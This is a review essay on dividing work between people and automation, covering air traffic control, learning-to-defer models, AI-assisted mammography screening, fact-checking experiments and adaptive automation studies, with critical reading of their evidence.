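Other researchers are building software that resolves conflicts without waiting for a human strategy. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents Agent Mallard, which uses predefined GPS-guided routes. It chooses from a limited set of options instead of searching every possible path, and checks their safety in a digital simulation of the airspace. So far, expert controllers have reviewed the agent and it has undergone initial simulation tests. Fuller testing is under way.

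Controllers supplied STAR's strategies partly because its designers did not want it to make strategic decisions that might clash with the controllers' own. If an agent can choose good strategies by itself, the argument that a human has to supply them is weaker, but the difficulty with A, B and C remains. If the controller is still managing C, the agent needs to know the controller's plan for C before turning A.

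Delegation deals with that by having someone state a strategy for each problem. This is worth the effort when the problems affect one another, but when there are many separate problems, instructing the machine may take longer than letting it solve the easy ones alone.

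## The case for dividing whole cases between human and machine

A controller who delegates has to think about each problem before the machine can start on it. Dividing whole cases removes that step for the machine's share of the work. The machine handles some cases from start to finish and people handle the others, with no approval needed from the other side. A case might be a flight, a medical scan or a reported social media post.

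### The trouble with replacing single steps

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that comparisons like the Fitts list can't improve coordination between people and automation. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They objected to the assumption that a machine can take over one step and leave the rest of the job unchanged, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought it more urgent to ask how people and machines could work together than which of them should do what.

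Suppose a computer takes over a controller's task of searching the screen for conflicts. Searching was also how the controller learned which aircraft were climbing and where there was room for a turn. Now the controller has to learn this some other way, and also has to check whether the computer has missed anything. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), which compares AI tools for designers with earlier automation, notes that monitoring a machine and diagnosing its errors often turned out to be more demanding than the original task.

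This criticism isn't automatically a reason to divide whole cases, since giving the machine all the easy cases also changes the person's job. But someone who keeps a whole case still does the searching, choosing and acting, so the steps that inform one another stay together.

### Flight-based allocation

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that dividing air traffic control functions between the controller and the computer makes them work in series, each waiting for the other. As the computer takes over more functions, the controller becomes a passive supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong.

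One proposal would have a human controller and a computer work in parallel, each with full control of different flights. The computer would begin with routine flights and take on more complex ones as it improved, much as driverless cars start out in limited areas. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, is developing a similar system called ARGOS.

Six professional controllers from Maastricht tried the idea in a simulator. Each worked for about an hour and a half with the same traffic, 104 flights in all and usually about 21 at a time. A simple program kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude, but it could not turn them or give them a shortcut. The controller had to resolve any conflict between the program's flights and their own, because the program had no information about the controller's plans.

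Colours on the screen suggested who should take each flight. For two controllers, the suggestion depended on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others on which part of the airspace it entered first. The fifth controller's screen suggested keeping every flight, and the sixth's handing over every flight. All six could ignore the suggestions and hand over or take back a flight at any time.

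Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. They preferred to give the computer flights crossing the airspace at a constant altitude and to handle climbs and descents themselves. One controller who did follow the suggestions found it hard to manage a single flight in an area where the computer was handling all the others.

The computer was in charge for 77% of the total flight time, but the controllers issued 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight, gave it a shortcut and returned it to the computer. Of the flights transferred between them, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. The controllers had therefore partly returned to dividing the work by function, with the computer responsible for the flights and the controllers directing them. A more capable program might have prevented this, and the controllers said they would have delegated more flights to one that could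 give shortcuts.

Controllers who delegated more did not report a lower workload, though the traffic was light for everyone. They all said they paid less attention to the computer's flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. Once, a conflict alert surprised a controller who had not noticed an automated flight approaching one of his own. He could have taken that flight back at any moment, but he said it had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (the computer's flights were shown in blue).

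SPECTRA had a similar difficulty when it gave whole conflicts to a computer, because a third aircraft could connect one conflict to another. De Rooij and his co-authors recommend giving flights that are likely to interact to the same party, human or machine. They would also let the computer resolve conflicts between its flights and the controller's, although the computer and the controller might then keep reacting to each other's moves.

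The simulation suggests that controllers can come to accept dividing flights with a computer in the same airspace. Their trust in the program was low after ten minutes of training but had largely recovered by the end. However, the simulation had no wind or radio conversations, and its pilots obeyed instantly. The experiment also had no comparison without automation, so it can't show that dividing flights made the work safer or easier.

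### Learning to defer

Scans are easier to divide between human and machine than flights because, unlike flights, they can't interfere with each other. The corresponding method in machine learning is learning to defer, in which a program learns both to answer cases and to recognise which ones it should pass to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation as an existing example. Software filtered out posts that were easy to identify as inappropriate, and human moderators screened the rest.

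Their mathematical version has two parts. A classifier h produces the machine's answer h(x) to a case x. A rejector r determines who answers, with r(x) = 0 if the machine keeps the case and r(x) = 1 if it defers. Let y be the correct answer, m the human's answer and c the cost of asking the human. The average loss for the whole system is

L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · (1(m ≠ y) + c) ]

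E is the average over all cases, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the machine's errors on the cases it keeps. The second counts the human's errors on the cases the machine passes on, plus a penalty for the human's time, on a scale where one error equals 1.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for each case:

- If the machine keeps the case, the expected loss is 1 − P(machine's best answer is right).
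- If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − P(human is right) + c.

The machine should defer when the human's probability of being right exceeds that of the machine's best answer by more than c, the penalty for asking the human, which may be zero.

Whether the machine should defer depends on how its confidence compares with the human's accuracy and on the value of the human's time, not on its confidence alone. If the machine has 60% confidence in its answer and the human would be right 55% of the time, the machine should keep the case. If the machine has 95% confidence and the human would be right 99% of the time, it should defer, unless saving the human's time is worth more than 0.04 extra errors per case.

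Suppose a clinic has 800 routine cases and 200 hard ones. The machine is wrong on 1% of the routine cases and 20% of the hard ones, and the human on 3% and 8%.

| Who decides | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| The human | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| The machine for routine cases, the human for hard ones | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Dividing the cases halves the machine's errors and takes a fifth of the human's time. Deferring a hard case prevents 0.12 errors on average, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.12.

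Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier together with the rejector can work better than training the classifier first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the human's accuracy. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, the human is always right about the larger one, and the classifier is too simple to learn both. Training the classifier alone produces a compromise between the groups that may do badly on both. Joint training can instead assign the larger group to the human and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

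One method adds "defer" to the possible answers. Training rewards the program for choosing the correct answer, and also for choosing "defer" on examples that the human got right. This requires a record of what people decided in similar cases, and it assumes that they will keep deciding the same way once the machine handles some of the cases.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence comes from a trial in which software determined how many radiologists read each scan. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those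 scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. If only one radiologist had read each scan, the number of readings would have fallen by 50%, so only a small share of scans can have needed a second reader.

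The main question was whether this let more cancers slip through. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

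| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, hence the 12% in AusDoc's headline. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval falls within that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it may have been better.

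The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Even if the number of interval cancers hadn't changed, 29% more detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, so we can't tell from higher sensitivity alone how many women benefited.

MASAI is good evidence for using a machine to decide where a second opinion is needed. It is weaker evidence for dividing whole cases, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also can't separate the effect of the machine's scores from the effect of its help with detection.

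### Automating the confident cases

Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises an analysis of more than 100 experiments, only three of which divided the work according to what people and AI each did best. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later fact-checking experiment that compared several ways of dividing whole cases. In July and September 2024, about 3,500 people recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They received 35 cents for each correct answer and could look things up. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

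A first round with 1,501 people measured how often they were right at each level of AI confidence. The researchers used this to work out which statements the AI should settle by itself. When people would see the AI's estimates for the statements left to them, the best rule was to automate any statement the AI gave less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true. People judged the others, a little under half of the total. The researchers then tested several arrangements on another 2,000 people.

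| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people see its estimates for the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was better than advising people on all of them, by 2.6 percentage points. People gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, so they sometimes overruled it when they should have followed it. Showing them its estimates for the remaining statements made almost no difference. Dividing the statements also cut the time people spent from about 45 seconds per statement to 20 or less, averaged over all statements.

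The gain over the AI alone was statistically reliable but only 1.6 points, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. An earlier study of radiologists supports a similar design. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), it was best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better.

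As models improve, people have less to add. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and his co-authors combined their measurements of people's accuracy with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, this time with internet access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. Having people decide everything with Sol's advice would lower accuracy to 83%. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy over Sol alone by only 0.4 points, which may not justify the cost of their time.

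### When the machine is confidently wrong

If a machine keeps the cases it is confident about, its confidence needs to match how often it is right. The fact-checking study sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. This calibration ensures that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% are true. Designers can do the same elsewhere only if they have enough past cases with known answers.

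The clinic example shows what can happen without it. Suppose the machine mistakes 50 of the 200 hard cases for routine ones and keeps them. If it is wrong on 20% of these, like the other hard cases, the total rises from 24 errors to 30, which is still better than either party alone. But cases that fool the machine into being confident may be the ones it gets wrong most often. If 30 of its 40 errors on hard cases are among those 50, the total is 50 errors:

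- 8 on the routine cases
- 30 on the hard cases it keeps
- 12 on the 150 it passes on

That is worse than letting the machine decide everything, and no person ever sees the 30 errors.

Calibration doesn't remove this problem entirely. Even with the best division between people and Sol, about 13% of the answers would not match the database. Roughly 5 of those 13 points would come from people, who would get about a third of their 13.9% of the statements wrong, and the other 8 would come from statements Sol had kept. Sol's true number of errors is probably lower, because a check of 20 of its apparent errors found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12. But an organisation that looks only at deferred cases would miss the errors Sol did make.

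### When the cases change

A deferral rule learned from last year's cases can become wrong when conditions change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the machine's error rate on the clinic's routine cases might rise from 1% to 5%. The old rule would still leave those cases with the machine, which would now make 40 errors on them. With the human's 16 errors on hard cases, the total would be 56, compared with 40 if the human decided every case.

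Agarwal and his co-authors say that designers can recalibrate a machine as cases change, provided the change is slow. That works only if someone keeps finding out the correct answers, and in breast cancer screening it can take two years to learn that a scan was misread. Software updates can cause the same trouble. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI used version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. A later version might be more accurate, but a clinic would need to check that a score of 10 still picked out the right scans.

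The people receiving the cases can change too. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this with a program that learns as cases arrive instead of from a fixed set of past decisions.

More hard cases also mean more work for people. If the clinic had 600 routine cases and 400 hard ones, the same rule would produce 38 errors, but the human would decide twice as many cases as before. If the human had time for only 200, the machine would have to decide the other 200 hard ones, and the total would rise to 62 errors. Dividing cases therefore requires spare human capacity or a plan for delaying some of the work.

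### When people see only the hard cases

People who receive only the cases a machine can't settle will look less accurate than before. In the fact-checking experiment, people working without AI judged 68.9% of all statements correctly, but the researchers predicted about 64% accuracy on the uncertain statements that people would still have to check. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the staff had got worse.

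People may also judge differently when they know which cases have been removed. Agarwal and his co-authors considered a rule under which the AI would settle only statements it classified as true, leaving people with an unusually large share of false ones. They predicted that people would be right 61.2% of the time if they judged these statements as they had when they saw everything, and 65.3% if they adjusted to the new mix. Organisations should therefore tell people how the machine selects their cases. Mozannar and Sontag's method takes people's accuracy from past records, so it would not account for this effect.

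Both figures come from a model of people who worked for less than an hour, so they don't show what happens to someone who gets only hard cases every day for months. In the clinic example, the human's error rate on hard cases could double, from 8% to 16%, before the division lost its advantage over having the human decide everything. Fatigue might raise it that far in some jobs, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

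Maastricht plans to use the effort saved on routine flights to handle larger or busier sectors with the same number of controllers. That would replace a controller's easy flights with more hard ones. If the computer failed, the controller would suddenly have to handle all the routine flights as well. Billings's rule that people must be able to manage without the automation would therefore limit how many flights the computer could take.

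One partial remedy is to keep sending people a random share of the routine cases. If the clinic's human took 80 of the 800, total errors would rise by only 1.6 on average. People would stay in practice and have some easier work between the hard cases. If the machine also answered those 80, the clinic could investigate any disagreements and might discover that the cases it was leaving to the machine had stopped being routine.

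## Does changing the allocation during work beat a fixed one?

Adaptive automation has to do better than a sensible fixed allocation to justify the extra handovers. Researchers have tested this, but many of their experiments changed more than one thing at once.

### Supervising a drone and a ground robot

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets in the drone's pictures, told the robot whether to continue or take another route when it stopped, and answered radio messages that used their call sign. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved, and participants had to press a key if they noticed. Busy people often miss such changes, so the researchers used noticing them as a measure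 of one part of situation awareness.

Each person completed four missions in each of three conditions:

- Manual: the participant identified all the targets.
- Static: halfway through the mission, the computer took over identifying targets and continued until the end.
- Adaptive: the computer took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements.

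The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions, and the workload ratings cover whole missions.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed significantly more movements with adaptive help than with static help (p < 0.02) and reported a lower workload (p < 0.001). The difference on the awareness questions was not significant. The relative improvement in noticing movements was about 35%, the figure in the paper's discussion, not the 54% in its results section.

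This is weak evidence for adaptive automation because the adaptive and static systems gave the same help in all but 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. Half of the missions had a harder radio task, and in those every participant fell below the threshold, so the adaptive system gave everyone the same help as the static one, at the same moment. In the easier missions, the adaptive system withheld help from three people the first time and one person the second.

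Better timing can't explain a 15-point advantage if the timing was nearly always the same. The advantage may have been luck, or the conditions may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe. The experiment does show that automating one task can free attention for others, since both kinds of help were much better than none.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the 13 people who received adaptive help in the easier missions caught up with the three who had not needed it. They saw this as a benefit of helping only those who need it. But four icon movements are a small sample. Someone who notices 40% of movements on average will notice at most one of four nearly half the time. Many people who score that low would do better on the next four even without help.

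### Choosing the level and the amount

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation independently of how long it was used. Participants controlled a changing situation while also doing a secondary monitoring task. They alternated between manual control and low-, intermediate- or high-level automation, with automation in use for 20, 40 or 60% of the time.

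The level of automation had the most influence on how well people did the primary task and how aware they were of the situation. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave better awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time with automation mattered more for the monitoring task, which people did better when the machine handled the primary task for longer. The share of time also had the most influence on the workload they reported from the primary task.

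The alternation followed a set schedule, so the better monitoring is evidence for giving people more help, but not for timing that help to their needs. The experiment also compared alternation only with fully manual and fully automated control, so it can't show whether alternating between manual control and low-level automation was better than leaving the low-level automation on.

Designers can't simply combine the best level of automation with the best schedule, either. Low-level automation worked best overall, but not when the machine was active 60% of the time, which was otherwise the best share.

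### What a fair test has to hold constant

Adaptive automation might improve performance because the machine does more of the work on average. Changing the allocation might also keep people alert, regardless of when the changes happen. Or it might provide help when the person needs it. Only this last explanation justifies measuring someone's workload, since changing the allocation on a timer could provide the other two benefits.

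Suppose a controller works for an hour with three quiet ten-minute periods and three busy ones. Without help, the controller misses one conflict in each quiet period and six in each busy one. Help makes no difference in the quiet periods, but it reduces the misses in each busy period to two.

| Arrangement | Overlooked in quiet periods | Overlooked in busy periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3 | 18 | 21 |
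| Help half the time, at unrelated moments | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Help only in busy periods | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Help all the time | 3 | 6 | 9 |

An experiment that compared adaptive help with no help would find 12 fewer overlooked conflicts with adaptive help. Six of these are due to having help for half an hour, whenever it arrives, and the other six are due to its timing, but researchers might attribute all 12 to adaptation.

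Leaving the help on all the time would work just as well here and would require no measurement. Adaptive help is better only if constant help has a drawback. For example, if constant help made the controller inattentive enough to overlook one more conflict in each quiet period, its total would rise to 12.

Researchers can isolate the effect of timing by giving each participant a matched partner, called a yoked control. The computer switches automation of a task on and off according to the participant's performance or brain activity. The partner gets the same sequence of switches, regardless of their own performance or brain activity. Both receive the same amount of automation and the same number of changes, so if participants do better on average than their partners, the timing is probably the reason.

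This comparison can't show whether dynamic allocation is better than a fixed one, because the partner's allocation changes too. Badly timed changes might be worse than none, so a full test needs both a matched partner and a good fixed allocation.

### Experiments with matched partners

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested 36 students in three groups of 12. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. For the adaptive group, the computer calculated an engagement index from brain activity:

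engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency bands, and a higher index is meant to show that the person is more mentally engaged. Every two seconds, the computer compared the index for the last 20 seconds with the person's resting average. In one 16-minute trial, the computer took over the joystick task when the index was above that average and returned the task when the index was below it. In the other trial, it did the reverse. A second group followed their partners' schedules, and a third group had a similar number of switches at random times.

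| Average of both trials | Own brain activity | Partner's schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload rating | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant, though only barely for tracking. They accounted for about 17% of the variation between people in tracking error and 45% in workload. The adaptive group's averages include the trial in which the computer helped at the wrong times. When it helped at the right times, that group tracked better and reported less workload than any group did in either trial.

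This is the best evidence that timing matters. But in the trial with well-timed help, the computer switched the task about every 14 seconds, and no group worked without switching. The other two groups rated their workload very high for such simple tasks, perhaps because the constant switching annoyed them. Well-timed switching may therefore have avoided an annoyance that a fixed allocation would not have caused. The number of switches may also have mattered, since pilots in an earlier experiment tracked better with frequent switching on a fixed schedule.

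Several of the same researchers found a different pattern in a test of sustained attention. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2004), people watched a display for 40 minutes, looking for a green letter K that appeared once a minute among two, five or nine other symbols. For one group, the computer added symbols when a person's engagement fell and removed them when it rose, and for another group it did the opposite. Each person in these two groups had a matched partner.

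Performance declined over time only in the group whose display became harder as engagement rose. Both the well-timed changes and the partners' unrelated schedules prevented a decline, so timing mattered mainly because bad timing did harm. A designer who misreads the brain signal could make performance worse than with no measurement.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used a more demanding set of tasks. Students had to track a target, manage fuel, watch for failures of an automated system and remember the readings on other displays. Brain activity determined when the computer took over the tracking. Four of the 40 students could not do the tasks adequately, which left 36 in the analysis. The last column of this table gives the adaptive group's advantage in standard deviations, calculated from the reported averages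 and spreads.

| | Own brain activity | Partner's schedule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed | 87% | 77% | 0.37 |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 0.26 |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 0.28 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | −0.15 |
| Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | −0.15 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 18 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so it can't confirm or rule out a useful benefit. The tracking result is still disappointing, because tracking was the task the adaptive system switched and the one that had improved in the 2001 experiment.

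Adaptive allocation may have helped people with complacent attitudes towards automation. When the allocation followed a partner's schedule, they recalled fewer display readings than less complacent people did, but there was no such gap when it responded to their own brain activity. The researchers had predicted this, but it is a single result among several tests and needs repeating.

Changing the allocation at a set time may restore people's attention without any need to measure their performance. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored automated engines over three half-hour sessions while tracking a target and managing fuel. One group had to take back the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of how well they had been monitoring. In another group, only those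 who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. Both methods improved monitoring.

### Johnson's meta-analysis

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies published since 2000 and found that dynamic allocation improved several outcomes. She gives her main estimates in standard deviations, which lets her combine studies that used different measures.

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
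|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An improvement of 0.35 means that the average person with dynamic allocation would do better than about 64% of the comparison group. Johnson calls the reduction in workload large, though researchers usually call 0.5 medium. The safety figure is based on substitute measures, such as situation awareness and responses to failures, because laboratory studies can rarely measure accidents.

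The main problem is that the averages combine studies that compared dynamic allocation with static automation and studies that compared it with manual control. In the invented example above, adaptive help prevents 12 errors compared with no help and none compared with constant help. The average of the two would be six errors prevented, although changing the allocation had added nothing. Johnson also included studies in which people chose when to switch, so the averages are not specific to adaptive automation.

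These figures should be treated with caution because they come from a single-author conference paper that gives its results as approximate. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a strange coincidence for three different sets of data. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, although its stated method included measuring that variation. It says that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and those based on performance worked worst, but gives no numbers for this.

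Johnson's account of Kaber and Endsley's experiment is also too favourable. Johnson suggests that adaptive periods freed people "at opportune moments" to catch events they would otherwise have missed. But the automation followed a schedule, and Kaber and Endsley attribute the better monitoring in their abstract to more time with automation. Johnson also says that intermediate automation improved performance, whereas Kaber and Endsley found the best performance at a low level of automation. Johnson's reference list gives the wrong title and journal for their paper.

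The workload result has some independent support. Johnson cites two studies, by Park and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that are missing from the reference list. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed both in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* and also reported lower workload with adaptive automation. They covered 14 studies, six about cars, and concluded that the benefits depended on the situation and the design.

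Almost nobody has tested whether dynamic allocation preserves skills, one of the original reasons for wanting it. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured skill over the long term. Two had people do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested that manual performance was slightly worse after adaptive automation.

There is also little evidence from aviation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature for the US Army in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*. Their search returned 2,555 results, about half of them duplicates. Only 13 articles had used adaptive automation in an aviation task, and their systems were too different to compare easily. Most of the other articles that reached the final stage were reviews or design proposals.

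### When changing the allocation is worthwhile

The case for dynamic allocation is strongest when demand varies widely and unpredictably and constant help would do harm, as when an operator needs manual practice but sometimes faces more work than anyone could manage. The handover also has to be easy, because a task that takes a minute to understand is poorly suited to switching every 14 seconds.

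A fixed allocation is likely to do as well as a changing one when demand is steady or when help is harmless in quiet periods. A ground proximity warning, for example, needn't be turned off when the pilot's workload is low. If busy periods are predictable, extra help can be scheduled without measuring the operator. Kaber and Endsley's results also suggest choosing a suitable level of automation before deciding when to change it, since turning a poorly chosen level on and off doesn't make it suitable.

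An experiment that could settle more of this would compare four arrangements:

- the best fixed level, which the researchers would identify in advance
- adaptive automation
- the same sequence of switches as an adaptive partner, at unrelated times
- a timetable that provides help in the periods when designers expect heavy demand

If adaptive automation beat the partner's schedule but not the fixed level, the timing of switches would matter, but switching would not be worth the trouble. If it beat the fixed level but not the timetable, designers could switch by timetable and leave out the sensors. It would have to beat all three to justify measuring operators and changing their work in response.

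Detecting an improvement of 0.35 standard deviations would take about 130 people per group, if each person worked in only one arrangement. The experiments with brain signals had 12 to 18. Testing everyone in several arrangements would require fewer people, but practice in one could affect performance in the next.

Suitable software already exists. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes simulated tasks in which researchers can vary when automation takes over, whether it acts by itself or prompts the operator to turn it on, and how often it fails. Students could be the participants in the first round, but a convincing test would also need professional operators, unexpected failures, and several weeks of work followed by a session without automation.

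## Who should decide when authority changes hands?

When a task passes between a person and a machine, either the person triggers the transfer (adaptable automation) or the machine does (adaptive automation). Supporters of the two approaches expect different things from them:

| | Supporters of machine triggers expect | Supporters of human triggers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Help arrives even if the operator is too busy or tired to ask | Operators know things about the situation that a trigger misses |
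| Workload | Operators don't have to manage the automation as well as their own work | Operators don't have to watch for changes they didn't want |
| Trust | People accept help that comes when they need it | People trust automation more if they control it |
| Awareness | Getting tasks back regularly keeps people involved | People who make a change know that it has happened |

Reviewers also disagree about whether the system should trigger the change (adaptive automation) or the operator should (adaptable automation). In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) quote a review that found a "substantial body of research" showing benefits from adaptive automation, but no equivalent for adaptable automation. Calhoun nevertheless argues for adaptable automation in a 2022 review. The imbalance may only mean that researchers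 have tested machine triggers more often. The favourable studies also compared adaptive automation with manual control or conventional automation, so they provide little evidence about how it compares with letting the operator choose.

### Early experiments

Inagaki summarises several experiments from the early 1990s in which people did a few tasks at once. In one, Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared doing every task by hand, having a computer do the tracking task, and letting people choose whether to automate tracking. People did the resource-management task more efficiently when they had the choice. This is evidence for choice over a fixed allocation, but in none of the three conditions did a machine trigger the switch.

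Hilburn and colleagues (1993) made a more direct comparison. When a critical event occurred, the computer either asked for approval before taking over or took over by itself. Performance was slightly worse when it took over without asking.

Two experiments by Harris and colleagues, however, showed drawbacks to letting operators decide when to turn on automation. In 1993 they found that tired people were less likely to turn it on, even when they were supposed to. In 1994 they found that automation could be less beneficial when a person triggered it than when the computer did, if workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. Rouse had predicted this kind of failure in overloaded operators.

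These results are compatible, because the same person may choose well when rested and able to see the work coming, but badly after a long shift or in a sudden rush. People's preferences are a poor guide to when they will choose well. In the SPECTRA experiments, qualified air traffic controllers preferred to allocate conflicts themselves but performed better when the computer did it.

### Choosing under noise

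Researchers have also used noise to test whether people under strain can manage automation. In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated process plant and then ran it for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. The computer changed the allocation in response to events for one group and in response to the operator's performance for a second. Operators in the third group changed the allocation themselves.

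No group clearly performed best. The people who made their own changes managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. One possible reason, according to Melman and colleagues, is that the performance trigger was not sensitive enough and rarely changed anything. If so, the result is evidence against that trigger more than against machine triggers in general. The experiment split 36 people into three groups, so it could also have missed a moderate difference in performance.

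Another experiment with the same simulation left the decision to the operator. Its 60 participants could choose the level of automation freely, were prompted to choose, or had to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, and requiring a choice worked marginally better than the other two. Part of the benefit came from people choosing more automation when it was noisy. So people under stress do sometimes turn to automation for help, unlike Harris's tired participants. But the noise was easy to notice and lasted a long time, which gave them a better chance to adjust than a sudden emergency would.

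### The US Army handoff study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested handoffs with 24 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. They used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks:

- pressing a button when a light came on
- retuning a radio after hearing their call sign
- keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick
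- keeping two fuel tanks near a set level

Automation could take over any of these tasks, and performed them about as well as a beginner or slightly better.

The software calculated the aviators' workload from the combination of tasks under way, not from physiological measurements, and used the simulation's script to estimate it five seconds ahead. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected the task whose automation would help most. If it fell below a lower limit, the software selected a task to return to the aviators.

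In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest the transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the software made the transfer, and the aviator could not refuse it or start one.

They also varied the display. The transparent version had an extra panel with the estimated workload, the limits that triggered a change, and some control over how the automation made its decisions. The opaque version had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations, in varying order.

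To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screen and asked aviators questions that tested perception, such as which lights were on; comprehension, such as which tasks the automation had recently done; and projection, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Aviators rated their workload every 30 seconds and again after each session, while sensors recorded their heart activity, pupils and gaze. The researchers measured trust by a questionnaire, how much aviators used the automation, and how long they looked at tasks it was doing.

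| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
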